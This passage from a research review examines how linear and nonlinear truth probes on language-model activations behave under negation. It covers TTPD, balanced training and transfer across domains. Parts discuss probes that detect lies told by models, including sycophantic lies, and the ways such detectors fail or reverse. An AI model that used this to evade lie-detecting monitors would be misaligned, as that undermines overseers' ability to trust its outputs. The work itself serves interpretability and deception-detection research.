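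Research on negated prompts gives some indirect support to the idea that models process the un-negated fact first. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Heads that support the original answer in un-negated prompts attend less to that answer's tokens when the prompt is negated. The model thus seems to reuse the components that support the original fact but reduce their effect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that OLMo2's accuracy on negative prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. The paper suggests this happens because some attention components form early and push the model towards the un-negated answer, even though other parts of the model respond to "not". Both studies look at the model's answers, so neither shows what a truth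 probe would detect in a given layer.

### Why did Levinstein and Herrmann see a reversal in late layers?

The layer account has trouble with the result that started the debate. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored well below 50% on negated facts in layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. By that depth, t_G should have taken over. Poulis and colleagues report that their affirmative probe transferred well as late as layer 25 of 32. The two experiments differ in at least four ways:

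| | Levinstein and Herrmann | *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | LLaMA 30b | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Probe | Neural network with hidden layers | Linear |
| Token | Last word before the full stop | Full stop |
| Data | Several topics, tested on a topic left out of training | Cities, tested on negated statements about cities |

The type of probe may matter a great deal, because a shift is guaranteed to leave the ranking unchanged only if the probe is linear. For example, a probe with two hidden units could read a single number x and compute max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1). Its score rises until x = 1 and then falls. If false affirmative statements lie at x = 0 and true ones at x = 1, they score 0 and 1, which is correct. If "not" adds 1 to every activation, false negated statements lie at x = 1 and score 1, while true ones lie at x = 2 and score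 0. The shift alone reverses the probe's verdicts, even though true statements still have the larger x and t_P is zero. Nobody has shown that this happened in LLaMA 30b, but because it is possible, a late reversal in a nonlinear probe needn't indicate a large t_P.

The choice of token at which the probe reads activations is a less likely explanation. Marks and Tegmark noticed that activations over a statement's last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, for example by whether it is "China", regardless of whether the statement is true. But Levinstein and Herrmann found little difference between using the last word and using the full stop.

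The data could matter because city statements follow one simple template. A model may finish combining "not" with the fact early in such a sentence, and later or not at all in a more varied one. Poulis and colleagues also kept the topic the same between training and testing their probe, while changing the polarity.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* compares four types of probe across several language models to test whether the model matters more than the probe. It examines each model only at the layer that seems best for it, which leaves late layers untested. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used a fairly late layer, layer 49 of Qwen3-32B, and found that their probe's results were robust to negation. But they trained the probe on both affirmative and negated statements, so their result doesn't show how a probe trained only on affirmative statements would perform at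 that layer.

In late layers, none of these studies changes one of the four factors while holding the others fixed. A direct test would be to train a linear probe and a SAPLMA-style probe on the same activations from layer 56 of LLaMA 30b and measure the AUROC of both on the negated facts. If only the SAPLMA-style probe reversed, its hidden layers would be the likely cause. If both reversed, the account in which t_G becomes dominant in later layers would need an exception for this model or this data.

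## Do better models, mixed training data or new probes solve the problem?

### More capable models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that LLaMA 30b may have been part of the problem. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested eight newer Llama models on six topics, including animals, inventors and Spanish translations. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The table counts the topics on which the AUROC was above 0.5.

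| Language model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, a SAPLMA-style neural network and three simpler probes performed about equally well. Bao and colleagues take this as support for their view that the choice of language model matters more than the choice of probe, at least among capable models.

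Their criterion makes the intermediate results in the table hard to interpret. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 passes, but if its scores for true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread, even the best threshold gives only about 54% accuracy. A probe that scored statements at random would pass about half the topics. If the topics were independent, it would pass at least four of six about 34% of the time. Passing all six or none is more informative, since each would happen by chance only once in 64 attempts. The probes on Llama-2-7B passed none, which suggests that they tended to score false statements higher than true ones.

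The choice of layer may also matter. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and its instruction-tuned version at layer 13. These layers are close to where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong in the instruction-tuned model, so probes a few layers later might have passed more topics.

Laubrock reports a clear reversal in two more recent models. The study asked six base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether statements about cities were true or false. It then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through each network. To measure how well a probe separates true from false, Laubrock uses a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

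d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and a lower AUROC gives a negative d′, which means the probe tends to score false statements above true ones. Probes trained on affirmative statements had a d′ of −1.28 on negated ones in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. Probes trained on negated statements separated the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly, so the activations did contain the information needed to tell them apart.

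Using linear probes, Laubrock also found a reversal well past the middle of a network, so a late reversal like the one in LLaMA 30b doesn't require a probe with hidden layers. The comparison is imperfect because Laubrock read activations where the model was about to answer, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann read them at the end of the statement.

Size can't explain why some models handle negation better, since OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B perform differently despite being the same size and coming from the same developer. The base models of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered the questions about negated statements perfectly, while those of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B improved substantially with post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

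A model that answers correctly may still have activations that mislead a probe trained on affirmative statements. Laubrock copied internal states between base and post-trained versions of four models to find which states accounted for the improvement in answers. From the middle layers onwards, the improvement came from states at the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's tokens also contributed, strongly in one model. Most truth probes read activations at the end of the statement, so post-training can correct a model's answers while changing little in the later-layer activations these probes read.

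### Training on statements and their opposites

Adding negated statements to the training data should help because t_P points in opposite directions for the two polarities. Suppose a fraction q of the training statements are negated, and half the statements of each polarity are true. The average true activation minus the average false one is then proportional to:

θ = t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P

With no negated statements, this is the direction t_G + t_P from before. With equal numbers of each polarity, t_P cancels. If t_G has length 1, t_P has length 2 and they are perpendicular, the truth signals are:

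| Negated share of training data | Signal on affirmative statements | Signal on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | −3 |
| 3% | 4.76 | −2.76 |
| 25% | 3 | −1 |
| 37.5% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

Adding a few negated statements to the training data barely changes this probe. Training on a balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements corrects the reversal, but it also stops the probe from using a feature that helped it classify affirmative statements.

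Marks and Tegmark tested balanced training by comparing probes trained on statements about cities with probes trained on the same statements plus their negations. The probes trained on both had higher average accuracy on datasets left out of training. Most of the improvement came from negated statements about Spanish translations, so the benefit of adding negations carried over to a different topic.

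Probes trained on "larger than" statements also became more accurate on other datasets when Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to the training data. The added statements don't contain the word "not", so familiarity with that word can't explain this improvement, though it could explain the earlier result. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both kinds of statement were over 95% accurate on affirmative Spanish translations. The improvement supports the idea that training on opposites cancels features that only sometimes coincide with truth.

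Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiments also show whether balanced training finds directions that affect the model's answers. They compared how far LLaMA-2-13B's answer moved when they added each probe's direction over the last word and full stop of a false translation. Let D be the probability of answering TRUE minus the probability of answering FALSE. The effect is:

(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements before) / (D for true statements − D for false statements before)

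For example, if D averages −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, a change that raises the average for false statements to −0.2 has an effect of 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |

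Adding negated statements about cities to the training data more than doubled the effect of the logistic regression direction, though it still moved the answer only a third of the way. Adding "smaller than" statements reduced the effect of both directions, even though it made the probes more accurate on translations. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this, but it shows that a probe can become a better classifier while its direction has less influence on the model. The test statements were all affirmative, so the experiment doesn't show how the model handles negation.

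Levinstein and Herrmann's mixed training helped much less, perhaps partly because negated statements may have made up as little as 3% of the training data. A neural network can learn more from those examples than the difference-of-means formula suggests, because it can apply different rules to different kinds of sentence. But a rule that affects so few sentences would do little to reduce the training loss. The two studies also differ in their sentences, layers and models, so it is not yet clear how much the proportion of negated statements contributed.

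### TTPD: a probe built for both polarities

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler designed a probe called TTPD, for "Training of Truth and Polarity Direction". It learns from statements with two labels: whether they are true and whether they are affirmative. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares several probes, gives the procedure as follows:

1. Save the activation at the last token of each statement, and subtract the average of all the activations.
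2. Find a truth direction by least squares. This means choosing the weights whose scores come closest to +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, as measured by the squared errors.
3. Find a polarity direction by training a logistic regression to distinguish affirmative statements from negated ones.
4. Measure how far each activation lies along these two directions, which reduces thousands of numbers to two.
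5. Combine the two numbers using two weights and a constant, then apply the sigmoid to get the probability that the statement is true.

With balanced data, step 2 favours t_G over t_P, because a statement's position along t_P doesn't indicate whether it is true unless its polarity is also known.

The polarity direction in step 3 is easy to confuse with t_P, the polarity-sensitive truth direction:

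| Statement | Polarity direction | t_P |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | + | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | − | − |
| Paris is not in France | − | + |

The polarity direction records only whether a sentence is negated. TTPD uses it to correct for the shift that "not" causes in the truth scores. Suppose true and false affirmative statements score 3 and 1 along the truth direction, while true and false negated statements score 1 and −1. No single threshold separates true statements from false ones, because false affirmative statements and true negated ones both score 1. If the polarity score is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, subtracting it from the truth score gives every true statement a 2 and every false one a 0.

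The published version of *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy for TTPD, both on factual statements and on lies that a language model told in 52 realistic scenarios. The conference slides give 93.8 ± 1.5% for the scenarios. In an earlier summary of the work, TTPD scored 95 ± 2% on them, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS. However, the abstract on the conference's poster page gives only 82% for realistic lies.

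These results show that a probe trained on short factual sentences can detect some lies in very different text, but correcting for negation may not have caused the improvement, because the scenarios differ from the training sentences in many other ways. Bao and colleagues found that TTPD behaved much like a difference-of-means probe on yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.1-8B. This makes sense if they trained both probes on balanced data, where the difference of means already cancels t_P. TTPD's main advantage should then be its correction for the shift, which matters less when the test set contains few negated sentences.

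### Could the general direction fail in some other way?

Balanced training cancels a feature only if its relationship with truth changes within the training data. Kretschmar, the reader who asked Bürger whether t_G might be a mixture of other features, gave the example of XOR(true, French), which is on when a sentence is true or French but not both. This feature matches truth exactly in English sentences, affirmative or negated, so nothing in English-only training data would lead a probe to exclude it.

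In French, the feature is on for false sentences and off for true ones. Suppose the probe's direction is g + x, where g represents truth and x represents this feature. If g and x are perpendicular, the probe's signal on French sentences is |g|² − |x|². The probe reverses if x is longer than g, for the same reason that an affirmative probe reverses on negated statements.

Kretschmar's other example, AND(true, end of sentence), would cause a different failure. This feature is on only at the end of a true sentence. Everywhere else it is off whether the sentence is true or false, so a probe that relied on it entirely could only guess there.

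Bürger replied by citing t_G's success on new topics and punctuation. He also cited the realistic scenarios, which he considered a particularly large change from the training sentences. He agreed that the probe needed many more tests, and questioned whether "elementary" features exist.

The scenarios are good evidence against features that change between simple statements and those conversations, but if all the conversations are in English, they provide no evidence against a feature that changes only between languages. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer formats. So the format of a conversation can affect how well a truth direction transfers even when negation isn't involved.

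Laubrock found this kind of reversal in probes that distinguish AI-written from human-written text. In Gemma 3, probes trained on newspaper text had a median d′ of about −0.5 on short chat messages. Features that indicated AI writing in newspaper text tended to indicate human writing in chats.

### Does handling negation show that a probe tracks truth?

A probe that handles negation can't be relying only on a feature that "not" leaves unchanged, such as how closely the terms in a statement are associated. But a probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed would still pass the negation test on any set of familiar facts, because adding "not" usually changes both whether a statement is true and whether people believe it.

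Separating truth from common belief requires statements on which common belief is wrong. If most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that detects common belief will classify that statement as true and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" as false. Testing the negated statement adds no new evidence, because the probe misclassifies both for the same reason. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably detect an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

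They did find evidence against one other alternative, that a probe detects whether an answer fits the pattern of the preceding text. They trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and applied them to multiple-choice exam questions, after showing the model five example questions with answers. The probes performed almost exactly as well when three of the five answers were wrong as when all five were right, so the earlier errors had little effect on how the probes classified the final answer.

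The same kind of probe was much less useful for filtering a model's own mistakes. Bao and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions from Llama-3.1-8B, of which 55.29% were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold would reject more wrong answers, along with some correct ones. But even a probe that handled negation correctly and tracked the model's beliefs perfectly would accept a wrong answer that the model treats as true.

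*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model has truth directions at many levels of generality. Some work across all domains, some in only one, and others fall in between. The domains include factual claims, logic and sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. If so, two domains may share a truth direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other.

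The arithmetic is a more general version of the account of negation. Suppose true and false statements separate along g + a in one domain and g + b in another, where g is the shared direction and a and b are specific to each domain. If g is perpendicular to both, a difference-of-means probe trained on the first domain has this signal on the second:

(g + a)·(g + b) = |g|² + a·b

If a and b are unrelated, a·b is zero and the shared signal remains, though scatter along a may obscure it. If a and b point in opposite directions, the signal can vanish or reverse even though g exists. Negation is the special case where g is t_G, a is t_P and b is −t_P.

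This makes transfer results, whether failed or successful, weaker evidence about whether a general truth direction exists. Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes t_P and leaves whatever factual statements have in common, which may include directions that don't help detect a sycophantic lie. Even a direction that worked in every domain might represent what a well-informed speaker would say rather than what is true, because the two coincide in most text.
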